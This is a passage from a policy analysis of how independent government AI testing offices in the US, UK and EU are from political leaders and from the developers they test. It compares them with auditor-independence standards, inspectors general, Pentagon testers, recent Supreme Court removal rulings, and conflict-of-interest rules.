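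The second change of name, to the present CAISSI, came between 29 September and 12 October 2026. Trump signed the order behind it on 29 September (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By the next day, the new term headed NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017). Reuters was calling the centre CAISSI by 12 October. The centre itself used the name on 16 October in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), guidance written with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.

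Reuters also reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with Commerce had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. The Associated Press wrote on 8 November, in a story published by ABC News, that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre seems to have formally stayed where it was, since on 24 November it was still issuing draft guidance through its parent institute, NIST (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

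Fall's resignation, Raman's acting role and the new names are public record, but the accounts of the co-management, the planned transfers and the informal reporting all come from anonymous sources. The two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press stayed anonymous to protect current staff from repercussions. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or Commerce, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

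The sources include a White House official who defended the plan, a Commerce official and two former officials. They agree that the White House was taking a more direct part in running the centre, so that much is probably right. The details are less certain, and being asked to report to an office doesn't prove that anyone there gave the testers instructions.

There is no public evidence that anyone has changed the centre's findings, though critics fear interference. Outsiders would have had little chance of noticing a change since June, when the administration restricted publication of the centre's assessments.

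### How the events compare with GAO's examples

Paragraphs 3.42 and 3.44 of the Yellow Book give examples of undue influence and structural threats. Although the examples were written for auditors, most of these events are easy enough to compare with them.

| Event | Who vouches for it | Closest example | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name and mission, June 2025 | Commerce Department | None | A government may decide what an office is for, though these duties to industry invite bias |
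| Burns's removal, April 2026 | Press reports, which also supply the motive | Interference in appointments; threats to a job for reasons other than incompetence or misconduct | Closely, if the reported motive is right |
| Invitation to co-manage, about April 2026 | One unnamed Commerce official | Authority to overrule a report or improperly influence it | Only if the co-managers could change or hold back findings |
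| Fall's resignation, July 2026 | Department spokesperson | None known | No public evidence of pressure |
| Second new name, autumn 2026 | Executive order and official documents | None | A name alone does not affect a test |
| Plan to move three officials, October 2026 | One unnamed White House official | Interference in staff assignments | Fairly closely, if the White House chose whom to move |
| Informal reporting, November 2026 | Two unnamed former officials | Influence over a report; a place in the reporting line of the activity under audit | The first depends on what the White House asks for; the second applies only to systems the White House is responsible for |

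Burns may have been removed for a legitimate reason. He had worked for two of the companies whose models he would be testing, which is a real threat to independence. But the usual remedy is to keep such a person away from work on those companies, and dislike of one of them would be a bad reason to remove him. His removal could also affect how his successors judge models. A director who thinks the White House is hostile to Anthropic has a reason to judge its models harshly, so undue influence can make a report too severe as well as too lenient.

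The informal reporting is harder to judge because "report to" can mean different things. It is ordinary government business if staff brief White House officials on finished results. But if those officials see drafts and suggest that a conclusion is unhelpful, that is close to GAO's example of influence over a report. The two are harder to tell apart when the arrangement is informal, because there may be no document setting out what the White House can ask for and no record of what it has asked for.

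Showing that the president had the legal power to do all this would not settle the matter, because structural threats usually come from lawful arrangements. For the centre in November, with an acting head and senior staff reportedly answering to the White House, it is hard to see how an informed outsider could be confident that the testers' judgment was unaffected.

### The case for White House control

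The best argument for political control is democratic accountability. Deciding whether to delay a model that can hack into power stations means weighing the danger of attacks against the cost to American companies and the country's position against China. Testers have no special authority to make that choice, and unlike a president, a NIST scientist who makes it badly can't be voted out.

The Yellow Book is largely compatible with this. It treats deciding which of an auditor's recommendations to carry out as management's job, and it lets someone other than the auditor request the work. The White House can therefore ask for a test of a model's hacking abilities and decide what to do about the results. But the democratic argument does not justify changing a finding that the model can write working malware. Voters need the original finding to judge whether the president responded sensibly. The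 White House needs to be less involved when its own system is being tested, because it could influence the result by choosing the scope of the test.

Coordination is also a strong argument for placing the office close to decision-makers. When the White House first responded to Anthropic's Mythos model, the officials weighing in included Cairncross, Lutnick and the treasury secretary, according to a Politico account that Transformer cites. Transformer names seven of these officials, none from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its work apparently had little influence. Having people near the decision might have helped, since even an independent evaluation is not much use if it arrives after the decision.

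By November, the centre's annual allocation was unchanged and it still had no permanent director, so there was little sign of the extra money and prominence that supporters of the arrangement hope for.

Most of the advantages of being close to the White House don't require control over findings. The three officials could brief the White House and bring back its requests without scoring tests or drafting conclusions. The centre could write up its findings before the first briefing, keep that version, and require any later comments to be in writing. A reviewer could then compare that version with the final one. This would make interference easier to find, though it would not protect the director's job.

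### UK AISI inside a ministry

The United Kingdom gives its testers no more structural protection. UK AISI's director answers to ministers through its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also promotes AI. In January 2025 DSIT published a plan to speed up AI adoption, and later that year it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covering the use of their models in public services. DSIT's Government Digital Service builds AI tools for civil servants. If UK AISI tested one of those tools, the builders and testers would answer to the same secretary of state, and only the internal auditors' test could apply.

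UK AISI is also close to the head of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as interim director. Transformer says such links partly explain why UK AISI has more influence across government than its American counterpart. It also notes that the institute's work feeds into regulation and that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

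This is some evidence that closeness can give an office standing without stopping it from finding faults in powerful companies' models. It is weaker evidence of independence, because an office can be candid with companies and still be cautious about embarrassing its own ministers. Leung's double role deserves the same scrutiny as the American transfers, because the person who advises on policy towards a company may also have a say in what the testers conclude about it. Her two posts are at least publicly known, whereas the three American officials had not been publicly named when Reuters reported the plan.

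Britain already has an auditor that comes much closer to meeting the external tests: the National Audit Office, which examines government spending. Its head is an officer of the House of Commons and can be removed only at the request of both Houses of Parliament. The National Audit Office could lead an examination of a government AI system and bring in UK AISI's specialists, so long as it kept control of the conclusions.

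### The EU AI Office and the scientific panel

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission's directorate-general for digital policy and has no separate board to appoint or protect its head. It both promotes AI and enforces the rules on it. When the Commission organised the office in 2024, it included units for AI safety and compliance as well as units for innovation and robotics. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a vote of censure, but that is far too drastic a response to a test report whose findings have been softened.

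When an EU institution is responsible for an AI system, the AI Act makes the European Data Protection Supervisor the system's supervisor. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, jointly appoint the person who holds that office. So if the Commission builds an assistant for its own officials, the assistant's supervisor is outside the Commission. But the AI Office still evaluates the general-purpose model the assistant is built on, even if the Commission is one of the model's customers.

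The Act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts, which has no counterpart in American or British law. The Commission selects up to 60 members for their expertise, and they serve renewable two-year terms. Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and must declare their interests publicly. The Act forbids them to seek or take instructions from anyone, including the Commission, when doing the panel's work.

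The panel helps the AI Office develop methods for evaluating models and advises it on which models pose systemic risks, the Act's term for dangers that could spread widely across the EU. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model. The panel's most unusual power is to send a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts.

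An alert lets the panel's outside experts warn the Commission about a danger even if the AI Office's managers would rather not look for it. But the Commission chooses the experts, decides whether to renew their terms, and may do nothing about an alert. The panel doesn't appoint the AI Office's head or approve the office's reports, so it would not count as an independent governing body under the Yellow Book.

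## Legal protection against dismissal and budget cuts

Like CAISI, most inspectors general (IGs) work inside a larger department or agency, but laws have protected them for nearly half a century. Since January 2025, the president and his budget office have severely tested those protections. The protections that held and those that failed are a fairly good guide to what a similar law could do for people who test AI models.

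### What the law gives an inspector general

Statutes create more than 70 federal inspectors general. The president appoints 36 of them with the Senate's consent and must choose them "solely on the basis of integrity and demonstrated ability" (Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, 2025). Agency heads appoint most of the others. The main protections block different kinds of pressure on an examiner.

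| Protection | What the law provides | Threat it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-partisan appointment | Whoever appoints the IG must ignore party and look only at integrity and ability | Bias |
| Notice of removal | The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons specific to that IG | Undue influence through fear of dismissal |
| Control of staff | The IG hires the office's own employees | Undue influence through appointments |
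| Access to records | The agency must open its records to the IG, who can also subpoena documents from outsiders | Undue influence through limits on what the IG can examine |
| Separate budget line | The president's budget shows what the IG asked for, and the IG can tell Congress that the proposed amount is too low | Undue influence through funding |
| Reports to Congress | The IG reports every six months, and the agency's head can add comments but cannot edit the report | Undue influence over findings, and the structural threat of working under that head |

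For the 36 IGs, this comes close to one of the arrangements the Yellow Book accepts for external auditors. But Congress has no vote on a removal, and the president can dismiss an IG for almost any reason as long as he states the reason by the deadline.

In 2022, Congress began to require detailed reasons for dismissing an inspector general (IG). Two years earlier, Trump had dismissed two IGs because he had lost confidence in them, and he refused to give lawmakers a more detailed explanation when they asked, according to The Washington Times (2025). The 2022 amendments also required an acting IG to be someone who was already an IG or a senior member of an IG's staff, as American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026) notes.

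### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into Trump's second term, the White House personnel office removed more than a dozen inspectors general in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the lawsuit that followed. American Oversight, an advocacy group critical of the administration, says at least 17 were removed. The president had not given Congress the legally required notice or individual reasons, as the chair of the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency pointed out in a letter to the personnel office.

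Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued, including those for Defense, State and Veterans Affairs. On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found that the president had almost certainly broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. Reinstatement required a finding of irreparable harm, meaning harm that money can't later repair. The president had denied them a 30-day notice period, which she called "a statutory violation, not a structural breach" (Government Executive, 2025). If she reinstated them, he could place them on leave at once, notify Congress and lawfully remove them a month later.

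Reyes postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court decided a case about the president's power to dismiss officials. The docket listed no appeal by 20 July 2026. That day, she told both sides how to proceed towards summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

A notice rule therefore gives the official very little protection and mainly helps Congress, which gets a month to object, hold a hearing or threaten a budget. The White House called the dismissed IGs "rogue, partisan bureaucrats". Some of them may have done poor work, but the statute requires reasons for each person because nobody can check an accusation that covers all of them at once.

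By November 2025 Trump had dismissed 19 inspectors general (IGs) and replaced acting IGs at five agencies, according to Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025). Eleven current and former employees of IG offices told the news site NOTUS that some of the new IGs had promoted the president and his appointees in ways that violated their offices' independence (*From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*). These employees may be biased against their new bosses, but if they are right, the appointment rule offers little protection, because only the president and the Senate judge a nominee's integrity and ability.

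Inspectors general have also had trouble enforcing their right to records. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, the Homeland Security inspector general complained to Congress in March 2026 that the department's "intransigence" was impeding a criminal investigation with national security implications. An AI tester in the same position would have no legal right to get its complaint to Congress.

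### Money and staff

Two days after Reyes's ruling, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told CIGIE that it would not release the money Congress had approved for the council's next year. CIGIE trains IGs' staff, handles complaints against IGs and hosts the websites of 28 IG offices. At least 15 sites with whistleblower hotlines went offline. The White House said that IGs had become corrupt and partisan and that some had lied to the public.

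Senators Collins and Grassley (2025) asked OMB to explain its "policy decision" and reverse it. In November OMB released nearly $4.3 million, enough to last until 30 January 2026, and Grassley said OMB would review the council's programmes. So two senior senators from the president's party got part of the money back in under two months. Nextgov points out that CIGIE's account doesn't lapse at the end of a fiscal year, so that autumn's government shutdown would not have stopped its work. But OMB has to release money before an agency can spend it, even when the appropriation lasts beyond the fiscal year.

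The next threat came in July 2026, when the House oversight committee approved H.R. 9725, which would abolish CIGIE and move its responsibilities to OMB. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725* (2026) would also end any council function that the bill does not assign elsewhere. Newhouse (2026), in *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*, reports that supporters cited a GAO finding that CIGIE frequently missed requirements when investigating alleged misconduct by IGs. Congress could fix that fault by setting deadlines. If OMB took over the work, the office that had withheld the council's money ten months earlier would set the standards for the president's own watchdogs. By late September the House had not scheduled a vote on the bill.

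Congress has protected IGs' budgets better than their staff. It rejected many of the deep cuts to agencies that Trump sought for fiscal 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), and on average it has not cut IGs' funding since fiscal 2024. Yet the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that by May 2026 the average IG office in a Cabinet department had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024. *Weakening the watchdogs*, an earlier Partnership analysis, explains that the administration can reduce staff without a vote in Congress by laying people off, paying them to leave or keeping posts vacant.

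The Partnership also found that in the first half of fiscal 2026, the offices issued on average 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than their 2020–2024 average. The offices at Treasury, Education and Housing lost the most staff and had the largest drops in investigative reports, from 54% to 59%. These figures don't account for scope, so a study of one clinic counts as much as a study of a whole department. The 43-day shutdown in the same period probably explains some of the drop, but it is less likely to explain why investigative reports fell most at the offices that lost the most staff.

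### The Pentagon's weapons testers

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the closest parallel to the head of an AI testing office. Congress created the post in 1983, when many lawmakers doubted that the military services could fairly judge weapons they wanted to buy. The director advises the defence secretary on tests under realistic combat conditions and approves the test plans for major weapons. A major weapon can't go into full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in combat. The buyers can still go ahead after a bad report, but the director's findings are on record.

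The law protects the director much as it protects an inspector general. The president must choose the director without regard to political party and must tell Congress the reasons for a removal. Reports go to the secretary without anyone else's approval, and Congress gets an annual report. The statute also requires a separate statement of the office's funding in the president's budget and entitles the office to "sufficient professional staff", but it doesn't specify how many.

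In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff roughly in half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, and appointed a new acting head. His memo cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work beyond what the law requires, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Each service has its own operational testers, which gives the claim of redundancy some basis. Congress created the director's post because those testers belong to the services that want the weapons.

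Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless. Critics doubted the official reasons for it because the office had reportedly decided shortly before to oversee testing of Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield. The director still had the same legal duties but about half as many people to carry them out.

An AI law that promised "sufficient" staff would have the same loophole. Setting a minimum number of technical posts, or requiring that Congress be told of any large cut before it takes effect, would be harder to evade. It may be more useful to copy the rule that the Pentagon's office must report before full production begins, which applies even when the office has half its staff. No American developer has to wait for a report from CAISI.

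### How much inspectors general achieve

These protections are worth having only if IGs do useful work. CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress* for fiscal 2025, the latest available, counts 1,999 audit, inspection and evaluation reports and about $65.6 billion in potential savings. That is roughly $17 for every dollar Congress spent on the offices.

Only some of the "potential" total is money that investigations recovered or that somebody now owes the government. Most of it comes from audit recommendations, including advice that an agency could put funds "to better use" by spending less, releasing money it had set aside or avoiding a needless purchase. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes CIGIE's explanation that acting on such a recommendation would make spending more efficient, but the agency may disagree with the recommendation, or agree and not act on it.

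For the previous year, fiscal 2024, Third Way, a think tank, splits the $71.1 billion total into $52.7 billion from audit recommendations and $18.4 billion from investigations. The offices' budgets came to $3.9 billion, so the return was about $18 per dollar, or less than $5 counting only investigations. The lower figure is still a good return, though it includes debts the government may never collect. The total also varies widely, from $93.1 billion in fiscal 2023 to $71.1 billion a year later, so one year's ratio is poor evidence that the offices have become better or worse.

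The ratio can also mislead because an office's return per dollar may well rise if it halves its staff and drops its least lucrative work, even though it then examines far less. An AI evaluation office would have hardly any savings to count. A better measure is how often somebody acts on a finding. GAO tracks this for its own recommendations, and one of its officials told FedScoop that agencies had implemented about 77% of those it made on duplication and cost savings between 2011 and 2026. An AI office could similarly count the reported flaws that developers had fixed by release.

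GAO also surveyed IGs, acting IGs and staff for a 2018 report on how IG offices function without a permanent head. They mostly saw little effect on the offices' ability to do their work, though some worried about the independence of acting heads. This is modest evidence that a vacancy is not always a crisis, but it rests on the opinions of people inside the offices, and most of those vacancies followed ordinary departures. An acting head who takes over after a mass dismissal and hopes to keep the job has more reason to be careful.

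### *Trump v. Slaughter* and *Trump v. Cook*

Because notice rules are weak, Congress might want to let the president dismiss the head of a testing office only "for cause", meaning for a serious failing such as neglect of duty. For decades this was the standard American way to make an agency independent, but the Supreme Court largely ruled it out in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026.

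Rebecca Slaughter was one of five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The president dismissed her because her service was inconsistent with his priorities, a reason the statute did not allow. Chief Justice Roberts argued against the statute.

1. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one person, the president, who must see that the laws are faithfully executed.
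2. The president can't do this alone, so officers help. The power they use is his, and he answers to the voters for how they use it.
3. He can answer for them only if he can dismiss them at will. The first Congress accepted this in 1789, and the Court confirmed it in *Myers* (1926), a case about a postmaster.
4. *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) made an exception for the FTC on the theory that it exercised no executive power. Later decisions abandoned that theory, and the Court now overrules whatever remains of the case, apart from the point that an agency with no executive power need not be under the president.
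5. The FTC makes binding rules, enforces them through its own hearings and sues companies in federal court. Those are executive powers, so the president could dismiss Slaughter at will.

In dissent, Justice Sotomayor disputed the third step. The Constitution has no clause on removal of this kind, and she argued that the founders disagreed about it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) adds that the decision left open the large question of what happens to "inferior officers", whose supervisors answer to the president.

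On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook* 5–4. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. The Court upheld the rule that governors can be dismissed only for cause, held that Cook should have had notice and a chance to reply, and let her stay in office while her case continued. It did not decide whether the allegation was sufficient cause.

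Legal commentaries differ on why the Federal Reserve is an exception. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) reads *Cook* as placing the Federal Reserve among bodies that exercise no executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) puts more weight on history, because the Court traced the Federal Reserve back to the early national banks, which presidents did not fully control. A testing office has a chance of qualifying if the exception depends on what an agency does, but almost none if it depends on the agency's historical origins. Although federal measurement is old, NIST's forerunner was an office in the Treasury, under a secretary the president could dismiss.

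### Whether testing and reporting is executive power

The argument that an AI testing office does not exercise executive power starts from a passage late in *Slaughter*, which five justices joined. It contrasts the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which an earlier case had treated as "merely in aid of the legislative function of Congress". An office that tests models by agreement and reports the results makes no rules, imposes no fines and can't force a company to do anything. Elsewhere, the Court described executive power as carrying out a law against private parties, which hardly describes running a test that a company can refuse.

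The same opinion also supports the opposite answer. Roberts lists investigation beside prosecution as a typically executive power. The passage about informative powers concerns help for Congress, while CAISSI is part of a department and mostly helps the commerce secretary and the White House, whose decisions can keep a model off the market. An office can help carry out the law without signing the final order. The Court also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist Congress itself but may not "foist" them on the president.

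The second answer is probably safer for an office that stays in the executive branch and whose results inform release decisions. The first becomes stronger if testing is voluntary, the office makes no decisions, and its reports routinely go to Congress. This makes it hard to give the office both more power and more independence. If Congress let it demand access to a closed model or license private auditors, it would look far more like the FTC. The NSA's director, who decides which models the federal testing scheme covers, already exercises a kind of authority that the president can almost certainly control.

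A law might still protect the head of a testing office from dismissal, because that head could be an inferior officer. Before *Slaughter*, the Court had accepted limits on removing inferior officers with narrow duties and no authority over policy, and it had twice upheld limits for officers appointed by a department head. A technical director appointed by the commerce secretary would fit that description better than an FTC commissioner does. But the government now argues that department heads can dismiss such officers freely. Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026) reports that a full appeals court agreed in June to hear two immigration judges' challenge to that position. A law that relied on inferior-officer status could be in court for years.

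IGs face the same uncertainty. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Integrity in Government Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that predates *Slaughter* by a year, would limit the reasons for removing some of them. After *Slaughter*, that limit is hard to defend because IGs can issue subpoenas. *Slaughter* did not strike down the duty to notify Congress, but the president can still dismiss an IG after giving notice.

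### What Congress can still do

Congress can still require notice and reasons before anyone removes the head of a testing office. To avoid the result in the IGs' case, it could delay the removal until the notice period ends, then have a senior career scientist take over until the Senate confirms a successor. A short delay is much easier to defend than permanent tenure, but a president might challenge even 30 days as a limit on his power. *Cook* would only partly help answer that challenge, because it concerned an officer with a fixed term and an agency with a special history.

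Fixed reporting requirements are legally safer. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work. A law could require the office to send Congress its results on set dates, with a classified annex where necessary, and forbid anyone outside the office to edit them. Ideally, the report would go to Congress and the secretary at the same time. IGs' reports pass through the agency's head, who has 30 days to send them on and another 60 to publish them. Reports for the second half of fiscal 2025 took 106 days to become public, twice the earlier average. The shutdown probably contributed, but the Partnership for Public Service could not tell how much of the delay came from the IGs and how much from agency heads. Even the 90 days the law allows is far too slow for an AI model that may be on sale within a month.

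Protecting the testers' funding requires several rules, because each of the recent cuts used a different method. A separate budget line would show when the White House proposed less than the testers had requested. A deadline for OMB to release funds would address the kind of withholding that affected CIGIE, and a minimum staff level would address the kind of staff cuts made to the Pentagon's testers. Congress would still be able to cut the budget, as it should be.

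Congress could also place an office in its own branch, alongside GAO. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) interprets *Slaughter* as leaving room to protect the leaders of such agencies from dismissal at will. But GAO has faced attacks from the White House and uncertainty over its budget, and Trump tried to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, who works in the Library of Congress. The Supreme Court let her stay in post while she sued but did not rule on whether he had the power to dismiss her. A congressional office also could not enforce rules against developers, and it might struggle to get early access to models or to the NSA's classified thresholds. It would probably work better as a second tester, repeating a sample of CAISSI's evaluations, than as a replacement for CAISSI.

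The bills before Congress deal mainly with the centre's existence, size and location. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee approved in June, would write CAISSI's present work into law, so a hostile administration could no longer abolish the centre by itself. It would also raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the ceiling that House appropriators allowed. The bill would order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more authority. Transformer puts the centre's funding this year at about $15 million, a third of it from a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The increase would help, especially if regular appropriations replaced the loan, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

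The Great American AI Act is more ambitious. Its sponsors had circulated a draft but not introduced it when Transformer described it. The bill would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST while keeping it in Commerce. The centre would license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models. Leading developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. Licensing is the sort of power that *Slaughter* puts under the president, so the draft would make the centre larger and stronger but give it a weaker claim to independence than it has now.

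Increasing the centre's budget or moving the centre would not make its head harder to dismiss, nor would it have prevented the administration's June restrictions on publishing the centre's assessments. A duty to report to Congress on fixed dates would address the publication problem and cost little. Congress could include it in the AI Security and Innovation Act without waiting for the study or for the courts to define executive power.

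## Dependence on the companies being tested

A statute could protect the head of a testing office from the White House and still leave the office dependent on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies own the models it needs to test and employ many of the people it might hire. The office takes no fees from them, but it can need their cooperation almost as much as an accounting firm needs its clients' fees, which can give it a similar reason to go easy on them.

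### Access, information and political support

GAO lists "undue dependence on income from a particular audited entity" among its examples of a self-interest threat. An office that tests closed models depends on access in much the same way. Only a handful of developers make the most advanced models, and an office that can't test them has little to report to Congress or its minister. If one developer stopped cooperating after a harsh report, the office would lose a good part of its work. Testers can have this in mind even if the developer never threatens to do it. If the developer does make that threat, the office also faces undue influence.

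Developers have held back access before. Politico reported in April 2024 that several companies had not yet given the British institute any models to test before release, despite having promised at the Bletchley Park summit to let governments test their next models.

A developer also decides what the testers see. It may hand over an early version and go on training it, or say little about how the released version will differ. The reason may be innocent, since the model is often unfinished when testing starts. But GAO's examples of undue influence on auditors include outside interference in choosing which transactions to examine, and a tester who has to accept the developer's choice of version is in a similar position. Repeating some tests after release would show whether the model had changed in ways that matter.

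Some of the dependence is political. By August 2026, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. OpenAI may sincerely want a competent tester, but if the companies an office tests are among its main advocates in Congress, its managers have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

### What is known about the access agreements

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements, memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said that CAISI and its existing partners had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan.

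The May agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. They also provide for information sharing and "voluntary product improvements", which presumably means the developer decides what to fix. CAISI can test in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. Many of those agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

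NIST announced all this without publishing the agreements, so outsiders don't know how many days the testers get, whether the developer must supply the version it means to sell, or whether it can withdraw during a test. They also don't know whether a developer can block publication or stop the centre from telling Congress what it found. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration disclosed neither the metrics for its separate testing framework nor the date when companies would start using them.

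British arrangements are similarly hard to assess. The government has published memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that mention work with UK AISI, but they are not legally binding. In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced a memorandum with the institute that extended their work from testing to joint research, with shared access to the company's models, data and ideas. An outsider cannot learn from any of these what happens if UK AISI and a developer disagree about the scope of a test.

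The European Union gives developers less discretion. Its code of practice for general-purpose models calls on developers whose models could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune (2026). Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's powers to demand access apply either way.

Some secrecy in testing agreements is reasonable, because a release date or an unreleased model's abilities can be very useful to a competitor, but a competitor would probably gain little from a clause on who may end a test. Governments could publish a standard agreement and keep the details of each model in a confidential annex.

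### Helping with a safeguard and then grading it

In September 2025, OpenAI described how UK AISI had tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes and versions with some protections switched off. The testers sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, which OpenAI used to change its filters and policies. Anthropic described similar work with both the British and American offices. This probably made the products safer, but the offices were then judging safeguards that their own advice had helped to shape.

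The Yellow Book calls this kind of help a non-audit service if it goes beyond the routine advice that comes with an examination. The client's managers must then judge the results and accept responsibility for them. The two sides also record what the auditors will do and the limits of their help.

Auditors can't provide some services, however well the client oversees them. They can't design a computer system that plays a significant role in the operations they will examine, or make more than insignificant changes to its source code. They can't run continuous monitoring of the client's controls either. They also can't do work meant to serve as the "primary basis" for significant decisions about the subject of the audit, because the Yellow Book makes that work management's responsibility.

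Under these rules, an AI office can explain its attacks to a developer. It can also publish a guide to building filters, because GAO generally sees no threat to independence in developing methods for wide use. But if the office's engineers wrote the code for a developer's filter or ran the system that watches for misuse, the office could not then evaluate either one independently.

The "primary basis" rule is harder to apply. It doesn't forbid a test that the office will report on, because that test is the examination itself. But if a small developer with no biologists privately asks the office whether its model is safe to release, and means to rely mainly on the answer, the office is close to making the decision for it. The developer should run its own tests first.

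By these standards, UK AISI's work with OpenAI looks mostly acceptable, provided that OpenAI chose the repairs. A less obvious problem is that after a dozen rounds of testing, the developer has adapted the filter to one team's attacks, and the team may mistake its own lack of new ideas for a strong filter. The American and British offices could avoid this by having one help improve a safeguard and the other grade it.

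### Conflict-of-interest rules for the testers

US federal employees are subject to criminal statutes and to ethics regulations that their agencies enforce. British civil servants are mainly subject to the Civil Service Code, the management code and the Business Appointment Rules, which apply largely through their terms of employment.

| Tester's situation | US federal employee | UK civil servant |
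|---|---|---|
| Owns shares in the developer | Commits a crime by taking a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their value, unless an exemption or waiver applies | Must declare relevant holdings and stay out of decisions that could affect their value |
| Recently worked for the developer | For one year, should stay off matters involving it if a reasonable person would doubt the tester's impartiality, though the agency can allow the work | Must declare the conflict, and the department decides what to do |
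| Is discussing a job there | Must step aside, in most cases from the moment of sending a CV or answering an approach with anything but a refusal | Should tell the department about an approach that could create a conflict |
| Leaves to work there | Can usually start at once, but can never represent the developer to the government on a specific matter that he or she worked on substantially | Must apply for permission in many cases, including after official dealings with the developer, and may have to wait |

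The American rule on shares covers the holdings of a tester and of the tester's spouse or minor child, and it treats a prospective employer's financial interests as the tester's own. The rule exempts holdings worth up to $15,000, but only in publicly traded companies, so it doesn't exempt even a few shares in a private start-up.

American law is more lenient about testers leaving to work for the companies they test. A tester can finish a report on a company's model on Friday and join the company on Monday, as long as she stopped working on its models when the job talks began. She is permanently banned from arguing with her old office about that test, but she can advise her new colleagues on how the office works. The ban may not cover the company's next model if that counts as a new matter. Senior officials also can't lobby their former agency for a year after leaving.

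In Britain, the appointment rules apply to the most senior officials for two years after they leave and to most others for one year. The department can impose a waiting period or limit what the person does in the new job. The rules have no statutory force, so a department that discovers a breach has few ways to penalise someone who has already left.

### Unvested shares, secondees and guest researchers

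AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over AI safety two months before any of his equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. Few people would find it easy to give up unvested shares for a government job.

The American statute is broad enough to cover unvested shares, so a new tester who keeps shares like these in an AI company can't work on that company's models without a waiver. The company might let the shares vest early as a favour. If the early vesting is worth more than $10,000 and isn't part of the company's normal pay policy, an ethics rule generally keeps the employee off matters involving the company for two years. GAO's examples include a direct financial interest but not vesting, so an office that adopted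 the Yellow Book would have to write its own rule on vesting.

Neither set of American rules deals clearly with competitors. A tester with shares in Anthropic may gain if OpenAI's model gets a bad report, but lawyers could argue about whether the effect on Anthropic is direct and predictable enough. The simplest rule for an office that tests so few companies would be to bar testers from owning shares in any of them.

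American agencies can borrow staff from universities and some non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but not from companies. But the institution lending them may get its money from someone with an interest in an AI developer. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes how Georgetown University kept paying Ben Buchanan while he worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, and the government reimbursed the university monthly. The Georgetown research centre he came from got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder had invested heavily in Anthropic's first big funding round.

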